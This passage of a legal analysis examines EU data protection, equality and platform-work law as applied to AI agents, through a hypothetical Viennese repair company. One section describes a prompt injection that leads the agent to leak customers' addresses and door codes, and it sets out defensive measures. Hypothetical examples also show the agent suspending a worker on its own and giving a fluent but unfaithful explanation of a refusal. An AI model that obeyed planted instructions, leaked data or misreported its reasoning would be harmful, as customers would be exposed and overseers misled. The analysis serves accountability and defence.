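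The repair company may share responsibility if it agreed to the reuse in return for a discount. By analogy with *Fashion ID*, it would be a joint controller for passing on the conversations, though not for the training. If the software house kept the conversations secretly, the repair company has a better defence. In a 2023 Lithuanian case about a Covid app, the Court held that an authority cannot fine a controller for what its processor does for the processor's own purposes. But a controller must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so a company that never read the terms could still be at fault.

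Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, has just dealt with reuse on a much larger scale. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but have now promised not to. The regulator told them that such training does not comply with the GDPR, partly because people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages.

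The statement is the clearest sign so far of how an authority will treat a developer that uses other people's agents as a source of data, although it doesn't name the companies and a promise to a regulator is not a court ruling. When developers collect training data from public websites instead, their roles depend on who decided what in each case, according to the consultation draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

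An agent's memory can cause a similar problem inside a single company. A customer might give her door code for one repair, and a year later the agent might offer it to an engineer working next door. The AEPD contrasts a single store, where the agent decides what to retrieve, with separate memories for each task, case and user. At a minimum, it wants companies to keep the memories for different tasks separate. If a customer asks to see or delete her data, the company must be able to find it in the agent's memory and logs as well as in the customer database.

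### Agents at home

The GDPR does not apply to a private person's purely personal or household activities. Someone who uses an agent to sort family photos or answer friends' messages is therefore not a controller, even if the agent sends an embarrassing message to the wrong friend. The AEPD's guidance does not cover home use.

The Court interprets the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the exemption did not cover a Swedish churchgoer's publication of details about fellow parishioners on a website, because anyone could read it. In *Ryneš* (2014), it did not cover a Czech householder's security camera that also filmed the street. A person who lets an agent publish information about neighbours, or uses it to run a freelance business, is probably a controller too.

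The household exemption protects only the user. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for household activities. If a company runs a personal agent and decides which messages to store, how long to keep them and what else to use them for, it is a controller for those decisions. The friend whose messages leaked may have a claim against that company, though not against the person who connected the mailbox. If the user runs an open-source agent and model on a home computer, there may be no controller, and the friend would have to rely on national privacy law.

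### When an attacker makes the agent leak

A stranger pretending to be a customer sends the Viennese agent a message containing a prompt injection, and the agent replies with the names, addresses and door codes of the last fifty customers.

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk, given the available technology and its cost. They do not have to prevent every attack. The leading ruling on security failures is C-340/21, about a 2019 hack of the Bulgarian tax agency that put data on more than six million people online. One of them sued for about €510 because she feared somebody would misuse her data.

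The Court held in December 2023 that a successful attack does not in itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the controller must prove that its security was adequate, and it cannot escape liability just because an outsider carried out the attack. To do so, it must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The repair company therefore has to show a judge what it did to prevent injections, and the woman with the door code does not have to explain how this one worked.

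The AEPD offers a simple minimum standard, the "rule of 2", which it adapts from a 2021 security rule for web browsers. An agent should never do all of the following without a person's supervision:

- process material from sources the company does not control
- have access to sensitive information
- take actions automatically

Its example is an agent that answers emails by itself. The company should not let it combine reading messages from anyone, searching the user's files and sending replies unsupervised. The Viennese agent has the same fault. The software house could let it see only the record of the customer it is talking to, once it has checked who that is, or have a person approve any message that contains someone's address.

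The guidance is Spanish and does not bind an Austrian court, but a judge looking for a standard could easily adopt it. The repair company would reply that agents of this kind are useful because they do all three, and that nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. The first point is weak if a cheap restriction would have prevented the leak. The second is stronger, because the law requires only suitable measures, but it is also a reason not to give the agent every customer's door code. The AEPD warns that the rule concerns only cybersecurity, so an agent that passes it can still collect too much data or keep it too long.

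More than one firm may have broken Article 32, because processors have their own security duties. The software house is an obvious second defendant because it designed the agent's access to the records. The AI company is a less likely defendant, because it may have kept its own servers secure, and a model's tendency to follow planted instructions is more naturally a product flaw than a failure to protect the data on those servers.

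### When the agent decides about a person

Suppose the repair company also sells new boilers in instalments, and the agent refuses a customer because a credit agency has given her a low score. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Court treats it as a prohibition, so the customer does not have to object first. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Unless a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

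Most of what an agent does falls outside Article 22. Sending an engineer on Tuesday instead of Monday, for example, does not affect anyone significantly. The AEPD looks for effects on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, for long-lasting effects and, at the extreme, for exclusion or discrimination. Refusing repairs in January to customers whom the agent considers unreliable could well count as a significant effect. Authorities also interpret "decision" broadly. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that merely showing someone particular content through a recommender system can be a decision, if the consequences are serious.

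An obvious way around Article 22 is to have an employee approve whatever the agent recommends. The Court closed much of this loophole in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), also in December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say.

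The ruling matters for agents because they work in steps. One agent may collect a customer's history, another may rate her reliability, and an employee may then click to refuse her. If the employee almost always follows the rating, the rating may count as the decision, and the employee's click does not shield the company. The AEPD also warns companies not to blame an agent's human supervisor for design faults, and notes that people tend to trust automated results too much.

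*SCHUFA* does not make every upstream firm responsible. The credit agency was a controller, using its own files for its own business. A software house that calculates ratings on the repair company's instructions is still a processor, and the rating is the repair company's decision. The Court also did not say how strongly someone has to rely on a score, and the degree of reliance is hard to judge when the score is one of twenty things an agent has read.

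When Article 22 applies, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complex formula or a list of every technical step is not. A company that wants to protect trade secrets has to show them to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

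This is difficult with an agent built on a language model. If the company asks the agent why it refused the customer, it will get a fluent answer that may not describe what caused the refusal. Rerunning the case with a higher income would be a better way to test whether income mattered, but the AEPD notes that the same input can lead an agent through different steps each time. A company that cannot reproduce its agent's decisions may be unable to comply. The right is still valuable to claimants because it does not depend on whether the agent's use is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

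A decision can also break the GDPR without falling under Article 22. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and agents can compound small mistakes. The AEPD describes an agent that sends a badly written query to a database, gets back incomplete data, treats them as complete and acts on a false conclusion. If the repair company's agent records the wrong customer as a bad payer in this way, she has a claim whether or not an employee signed the refusal. The engineer with the suspended account can use these rules as well as those for platform workers.

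### Compensation under Article 82

Anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller or processor. The Court held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach without damage is not enough, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The claimant in that case was upset to learn that the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to predict his political sympathies.

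Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for non-material harm. This is a major difference from product liability, where distress counts only if it amounts to a medically recognised illness. In the Bulgarian case, the Court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), where a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person, the Court accepted that worry or annoyance can be enough if the applicant proves it and its consequences. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough, so a customer of a German electronics shop could not recover for his fear of misuse if, as it appeared, the stranger who briefly received his papers had never read them.

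The woman with the door code has a good claim on this basis, because a stranger has her address and can enter her home. Article 82 has no closed list of losses, so she can claim for the worry and for a new lock if she paid for one. Financial loss is enough on its own, so the customer who had to take out a more expensive loan elsewhere could claim the difference if an unlawful refusal caused it. If an agent orders the wrong boiler without misusing anyone's data, the GDPR does not cover the loss, however large.

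The Court confirmed in late 2023 that fault is presumed, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness and the controller must prove it was not responsible. Giving the right instructions does not excuse a controller. In 2024 the Court ruled that a German legal publisher could not escape liability just by blaming an employee for advertising sent to a lawyer who had objected to it. An agent isn't an employee, but a judge is unlikely to be more lenient with a company that told its agent never to reveal door codes and left it able to do so.

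A processor is liable only if it broke one of the GDPR's duties for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. When several firms are responsible for damage from the same processing, each owes the victim the full amount, as under product liability law. If both the repair company and the software house breached their security duties, the woman can choose whichever is easier to sue.

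These rules address much of Benifei's complaint that victims cannot prove fault, at least where personal data are involved. They do less to make suing worth the cost, because awards tend to be small. In November 2024, Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for people whose only harm was losing control of their data when outsiders harvested Facebook profiles. Few people will hire a lawyer for €100, although an organisation suing on behalf of fifty customers at once might.

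### Amendments and guidance still to come

Article 22 has not changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties but did not amend it, and the separate data package that would amend it is still a proposal. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's version would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seemed to agree in the spring. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text no longer contained the change.

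EU governments settled their common position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and aims to make AI training easier. It is only a starting point for negotiations with the Parliament. On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR amendments as planned.

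Companies are also waiting for joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In January, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, promised the guidelines for later in 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, reported in March that a draft would come within months. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* said to expect a draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year. As of 5 December, the Commission and the EDPB do not appear to have published a draft.

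## Who answers when an agent discriminates

The Viennese agent could use only accurate data, keep every door code secret and still offer less work to engineers with foreign-sounding names. Those engineers would have to rely on the EU's equality directives, which do not mention software. Under these directives, the company that hires people or serves customers is usually responsible, whatever tool it used. It is therefore fairly easy to say who is responsible, but much harder to find out that anything unlawful happened.

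### Protected grounds at work and in shops

| Ground | At work | When buying goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, including housing |
| Sex | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No |

Directive 2000/43, available on EUR-Lex, deals with racial and ethnic origin and has the widest scope, since it also covers education, healthcare and social security. Two directives deal with sex discrimination. Directive 2006/54 covers hiring, promotion, training, working conditions and pay, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. Directive 2004/113 covers goods and services but not the content of media or advertising, according to the European Parliament's *Equal treatment between women and men*. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) deals with the other four grounds, and only at work.

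"Work" includes access to self-employment. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied Directive 2000/78 to a freelance video editor who lost his contract with Polish public television after he posted a song in support of same-sex couples. The Viennese engineers are therefore protected even if they are not employees.

Customers have less protection. If the agent makes people over seventy wait longer for a repair, EU equality law does not help them. The Commission proposed closing this gap in 2008, but every national government must agree, and they never have. States can go further on their own. Germany prohibits age discrimination in many everyday consumer contracts, so the delay could break equality law there. Austria's protection for customers covers ethnic origin, sex and disability but not age.

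The directives also do not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and the Court has interpreted ethnic origin rather narrowly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish car finance company demanded extra proof of identity from a Danish citizen because he was born in Bosnia. The Court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. An agent that scores people lower because of their names is easier to challenge, because a name indicates ethnic origin more directly than a country of birth does.

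Another gap is discrimination that exists only when two grounds are combined, which the Court refused to recognise in *Parris* (2016). This could matter for language models. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced when it wrote CVs, and rated older men highest. If an employer's agent rejects older women but treats older men well and young women adequately, the employer might pass separate tests for age and sex discrimination.

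### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

Suppose the repair company uses an agent to shortlist applicants for office jobs. Over a year the company receives 400 applications, half of them from people under 45.

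| Age | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 45 and over | 200 | 30 | 15% |

An older applicant is half as likely as a younger one to reach the shortlist. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in ten thousand. If each group had only twenty applicants, with six younger and three older applicants shortlisted, the rates would still be 30% and 15%, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Small employers may therefore discriminate for years without leaving usable statistics.

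If the company told the agent to prefer people under 45, the discrimination is direct. If the agent gives extra points for a degree from the past ten years, the rule appears neutral but mostly excludes older people. The company must then show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. It might argue it needs people with up-to-date software skills. A judge could reply that a short test would measure those skills better than the date on a diploma.

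American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The Court of Justice has set no such threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a British length-of-service requirement. The Court thought this gap too small on its face, but said a smaller one could be enough if it persisted for a long time. A gap between rates of 30 and 15 per cent should be safely large enough.

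When an agent runs on a language model, it may be impossible to tell which rule it applied. It might infer applicants' ages from their graduation dates and mark down the older ones, or it might favour phrases that younger people tend to use. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that courts should treat more algorithmic bias as direct discrimination. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters most for race and sex, because employers can hardly ever justify direct discrimination on those grounds. It matters less for age, because Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 lets member states allow employers to justify even direct discrimination.

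Claimants may not need to explain why an agent disadvantaged them. In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. Applying British law based on the EU directives, it held that the candidates did not have to explain why the test disadvantaged them. The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, but its reasoning suits agents well, because a court can treat the use of the agent as the practice being challenged and compare the results for different groups.

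### The employer is liable without fault

In 1990 the Court held that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on proof of fault. A Dutch training centre had turned down Elisabeth Dekker, whom it thought the best candidate for a job, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her maternity leave. The Court confirmed the rule for Germany in *Draehmpaehl* (1997). An employer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it bought a reputable agent and did not know the agent was biased. It can still argue that the agent did not discriminate, or that the disadvantage was justified.

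In the United States, Connecticut legislation has explicitly barred employers since October 2026 from using an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim, Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Victims may recover little even when they don't have to prove fault. The directives require effective and dissuasive sanctions but leave the choice of sanction to the member states, and they do not require an employer to hire the victim. Under Austrian law, an applicant who would have got the job without the discrimination is entitled to at least two months' pay. If the employer proves that she would not have got it even then, the limit is €500. In the example, 170 older people missed the shortlist. If older applicants had been shortlisted at the same rate as younger ones, 30 of the 170 would have been on it, but nobody can say which 30. Most of the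 170 could claim at most €500.

### Suing the supplier

The best-known case against a supplier is American. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected with the help of Workday's software.

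The discrimination case against Workday depends on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", someone who acts on another's behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court would not treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that employers might have delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make Workday their agent.

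On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin went further under California law, ruling that Workday can be directly responsible for its own part in the screening whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that two weeks later she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims.

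Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes as meeting a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up this group and refuse permission for wider class actions, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

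Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. It argues that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from almost 500 that did not. If that comparison holds up, it would weaken the claim considerably, but so far it is only Workday's argument.

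A claimant like Mobley would find it harder to sue the supplier in the EU. But Directive 2000/78 applies to "all persons" in relation to recruitment conditions, a phrase that isn't limited to employers. The Court has also looked beyond the formal employer. In *Asociația Accept* (2013), a football club could be held responsible for homophobic remarks by a man who presented himself as its boss but had no legal power to hire. In a 2020 case about an Italian lawyer's remarks on the radio, the Court asked whether the speaker had, or seemed to have, a decisive influence on recruitment. A claimant could argue that software which removes 85 per cent of older applicants also has a decisive influence.

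That argument is untested, and both rulings concerned public statements. A claimant also needs a national law that applies to the supplier, because a directive alone does not bind a private firm. National employment rules are mostly written for employers. An instruction to discriminate counts as discrimination, but a developer whose model has picked up a bias from its training data has not instructed anyone to discriminate. The developer is even less involved in the decision than the integrator, and may not know that its model is screening CVs.

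Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, criticised the EU's liability proposals for focusing on material harm and ignoring bias. The revised Product Liability Directive did not fix this, because it does not count discrimination as damage. In most cases the software house will pay for a biased agent only if the repair company can claim against it under their contract.

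The Netherlands has shown that national law can apply to a firm other than the employer. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated on the basis of sex in how Facebook showed job adverts. Campaigners had placed adverts without choosing an audience by sex, and Facebook's algorithm showed one for a receptionist overwhelmingly to women, although the employers had not asked for this. Directive 2004/113 excludes the content of adverts, but the complaint was about who saw them. The institute's decisions are not binding, but France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about Facebook later that year.

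However, Facebook delivers the adverts itself and decides person by person who sees them. A software company that rents out a shortlisting agent does something similar if it runs the agent on its own servers, but a developer that only supplies the model does not.

### How the burden of proof shifts

Under Article 10 of Directive 2000/78, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. The race directive has the same rule in Article 8. According to the preamble to Directive 2000/78, national rules may allow claimants to use statistics. The shortlisting figures above would probably be enough for the first step.

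Secrecy can count against the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same rule could well apply to an agent that nobody can explain, provided that someone has figures showing that one group does worse on average.

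A court in Bologna applied similar reasoning to an algorithm on 31 December 2020. Deliveroo had ranked its riders by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times. Higher-ranked riders could choose their shifts earlier in the week. The system took no account of why a rider had missed a shift, so someone on strike lost points just like someone who had overslept. The court held that this was indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the trade unions that had sued. It criticised the company for not explaining how the algorithm worked. The unions did not have to identify a rider who had lost a particular shift.

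The employer can also win at the second step. Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face because she is Black, and that she had to shine a lamp on herself during exams. In December 2022 the Dutch institute presumed discrimination, partly because of published research on face detection, and told the university to disprove it, even though the software came from another company. The university produced log data, and on that basis the institute found in October 2023 that there was no evidence the software had worked worse for her than for other students.

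An employer therefore needs access to its supplier's records. According to Law360, the judge in Mobley's case ruled in June 2026 that lawyer-client confidentiality protects Workday's bias tests. If the software house in Vienna kept its tests secret in the same way, the repair company would have little evidence to rebut a presumption of discrimination. A sensible employer would ask for the test results before signing a contract.

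### When the applicant has nothing to show

Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer in her forties, applied to a German company that had advertised for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her without an interview and soon published a similar advert. She applied again, and it rejected her again. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, but she did not know whether the company had hired anyone.

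In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right under the EU equality directives to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But it added that an employer's complete refusal to provide information can be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination, along with others such as the applicant's suitable qualifications and the employer's failure to interview her. The German federal labour court still dismissed her claim the following year.

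Applicants screened by an agent are in a worse position than Meister, who could at least see a suspicious second advert. Someone rejected two minutes after applying may not know that software made the choice, and does not know how it treated the other 399 applicants.

If the decision was automated, the applicant can use the GDPR's access right to ask for her own data and an explanation of how the agent used them. She cannot get the other applicants' data, so she will not learn the two shortlisting rates. She may not need them, because indirect discrimination, in the directives' wording, requires a rule that "would put" a group at a disadvantage. If the explanation shows that recent degrees earned extra points, she can use general population figures to argue that such a rule disadvantages people over 45.

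A Finnish credit case shows how much an explanation can achieve. A company refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score that took account of sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It emerged that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine. That scoring system assigned fixed points to each trait, which a language model does not do.

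The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the agent's output. It covers recruitment, but again the employer need not provide information about other applicants. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but apparently not Article 86, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act inadequate more generally on the fairness of agents' decisions.

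### Equality bodies and their inquiries

Both rights depend on an individual who suspects something and asks, but a public body can look at all 400 applications. Article 13 of the race directive already required each state to have an equality body to help victims, carry out surveys and publish reports. Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, which states had to transpose by 19 June 2026, extend this requirement to the other grounds of discrimination. They also require equality bodies to have enough staff and money, the ability to conduct inquiries with access to the necessary information, and some right to act in court. States can still choose whether a body sues in its own name, sues for victims or only supports them.

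An inquiry by an equality body is the most promising way around *Meister*. The body can compare shortlisting rates, which no applicant can do alone, and under Article 77 of the AI Act it can also obtain the documents that firms must keep about high-risk systems. However, the duty to keep them starts only in December 2027. Equality bodies also have to choose which cases to take, and the new directives do not entitle an applicant to an inquiry.

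The data needed to test for discrimination may also be missing. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data provided did not include it. European employers usually know applicants' ages from their CVs but rarely record ethnic origin, and the GDPR restricts collecting such data for bias tests.

### What tests of language models have found

Researchers can avoid that problem by writing the CVs themselves and changing only the name. The largest recent test is *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), in which An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men but scored Black men lower. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

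Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the task more like real recruitment by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men, and telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably remove the differences. The directives also protect white men, so an employer could be liable for this bias.

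The result also supports making the employer responsible. The software house could test its agent thoroughly and find no bias, and the repair company could then introduce one by pasting in a paragraph from its careers page. But the repair company is the firm least able to notice the bias.

Having a person check the shortlist may not reduce discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. People working alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to 90 per cent of the time.

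Newer models have replaced the ones in the first two studies, and the third used a simulated AI instead of a real model. None tested an agent running a whole recruitment process, and all three used American ideas of race. Their numbers are therefore poor evidence about any particular European employer. In the Pocornie case, though, general research helped raise a presumption of discrimination, and an applicant could try to use these studies in the same way. The employer would reply that its agent uses a different model with different instructions.

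Audits by employers also have weaknesses. Sellers mentions Stanford University research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups. New York City has required annual audits of such tools since 2023, but Mills reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.

An equality body could instead test the agent an employer actually uses by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in age or name. The results would give a court the two rates that Galina Meister did not have. French criminal courts already accept evidence from similar tests of human recruiters, and the tests are easier to run on an agent because it can read several hundred applications in an afternoon.

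## When an agent manages platform workers

An engineer who suspects that the Viennese agent is giving him less work has to ask the repair company for information, and he may not get much. The Platform Work Directive regulates management by software in more detail than any other EU law, but it applies only to digital labour platforms. If the repair company were one, the directive would require it to explain beforehand how the agent assigns jobs and would forbid it from letting the agent suspend anyone.

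### Which companies are platforms

Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a digital labour platform is a company whose service meets four conditions:

- The company provides it at least partly online, for example through an app.
- Customers request it.
- Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of it.
- The company uses automated systems to monitor those individuals, or to make or support decisions about them.

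The Viennese repair company meets all four. A website that only lists local heating engineers does not because, according to the preamble, a platform must play a significant part in matching customers with workers. It doesn't matter where the company has its headquarters, as long as people do the work in the EU.

Suppose a factory employs twelve engineers to maintain its own boilers and rents the same agent from the same software house. The agent assigns the jobs, rates the engineers and locks one of them out of the rota after misreading a complaint. The directive does not apply, because the factory isn't selling a service that customers order online. Its engineers have to rely on the GDPR, the AI Act and national employment law.

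A company that employs its workers can still fall under the directive. A plumbing firm with employed staff, an online booking form and an agent that plans the rounds also seems to meet all four conditions. The preamble distinguishes platforms from traditional services such as taxi dispatch but does not specify when a traditional firm that starts using an agent becomes a platform, so some firms may become platforms without realising it.

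### Employed and self-employed workers

Articles 7 to 11, on personal data and automated decisions, cover everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed. The rules on safety and on consulting staff cover only employees.

Under Article 5, courts must presume that an engineer is an employee if the facts point to direction and control, even if his contract calls him self-employed, unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include the platform's use of automated systems. If the agent sets the engineers' prices and lowers their ratings for refusing jobs, this is evidence that they are employees of the repair company. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the Commission estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status.

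### Data the agent may not use

Article 7 forbids a platform from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work. The platform also may not use them to predict, for instance, whether someone will join a strike, or to infer traits such as ethnic origin, health or union membership. The ban on inferring these traits makes it harder to test for bias. The platform may compare an engineer's selfie with his stored photo, but may not search a database of faces to identify him.

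The preamble rules out the worker's consent as a legal basis because few people can refuse a company that controls their income.

These bans are easier to follow with a simple scoring program than with a language model. If the agent reads all of an engineer's messages, it may well note that he seems exhausted or is going through a divorce. The repair company would then be processing data about his emotional state, even though nobody asked the agent to look for it. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work is narrower because it covers only conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

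### Information before the work starts

A platform must always carry out a data protection impact assessment for these systems, ask workers for their views and give the result to workers' representatives.

Article 9 also requires the platform to tell workers which decisions the system makes or supports, which data and main parameters it uses, how much weight each parameter has, and what can lead to a suspension. Workers must receive a short version of this information by their first working day, and again before any change that affects their working conditions. They can ask for a detailed version at any time. They can also take their ratings to another platform.

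For an agent built on a language model, it may be impossible to state how much each parameter counts in a decision, because even the software house does not know. The practical answer is probably to rank engineers with an ordinary formula based on distance, qualifications and ratings, and to use the model only for messages.

### Only a person may suspend an account

Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The Viennese agent suspended the engineer by itself, so the repair company would have broken this rule even if the complaint against him had been genuine.

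The directive does not specify how much thought the person has to give the decision. An employee who approves forty suspensions in a morning is hardly making a decision in each case. Article 10 does require the people who oversee the system to have the training and authority to overrule it, and it protects them from dismissal for doing so. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar question under the GDPR, after Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Courts could easily apply the same reasoning to Article 10.

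An agent can also stop giving a worker jobs without closing the account, and under the preamble, limiting a worker's access to assignments counts as restricting the account. If the agent offers an engineer no jobs for a month because of his ratings, a person should have made that decision, but offering him two jobs in a day instead of three is ordinary allocation. An agent that ranks engineers again for every job could gradually exclude one of them without making a decision that he could challenge.

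At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how the system's decisions affect workers. If it finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, or finds a high risk of discrimination, it must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by switching the system off.

### Explanation, correction and compensation

Mistaken suspensions may be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers.

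Under Article 11, the engineer can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person at the company. If the company suspends him or refuses to pay him, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can then ask for a review, and the company must answer in writing within two weeks.

If the decision infringed his rights, the company must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If "the decision" here means the original suspension, an engineer who asks for a review on the tenth day could receive his answer ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake.

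The company might also argue that a suspension was mistaken but didn't infringe any of the engineer's rights. If the agent alone suspended him, he can cite Article 10. If a manager read the complaint carefully but misjudged it, the engineer would need another basis for his claim, such as his contract or the GDPR's rule on accurate data.

When the company cannot correct the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. Article 18 also requires states to provide redress, including compensation, for breaches of any right in the directive. The engineer could therefore claim the income he lost during an unlawful suspension. Product liability law treats such lost income as a pure economic loss. A trade union can bring the case for him, and the court can order the platform to disclose confidential evidence.

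However, Article 11 does not apply to "business users" under a 2019 regulation on online intermediaries, who are roughly people who sell to consumers through somebody else's website. The Viennese engineers are probably business users if they contract directly with customers and the app only brings them together, but probably not if customers buy the repair from the company. The 2019 regulation also requires intermediaries to give reasons for a suspension, and larger ones must have a complaints procedure, but it sets no two-week deadline. Article 10 still protects business users from suspension by an agent alone.

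### Safety at work

Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems increase the risk of accidents, stress or physical strain, and forbids them to put undue pressure on workers. Suppose the agent shortens the time it allows for a repair whenever engineers finish early. Engineers may soon start skipping safety checks on gas boilers, even though nobody has set an unreasonable target. The platform would have to look for this risk and prevent it.

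Article 12 protects self-employed engineers only if a court decides that they are really employees, although gas is just as dangerous to them. Simet and Bacciarelli report that platform drivers in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

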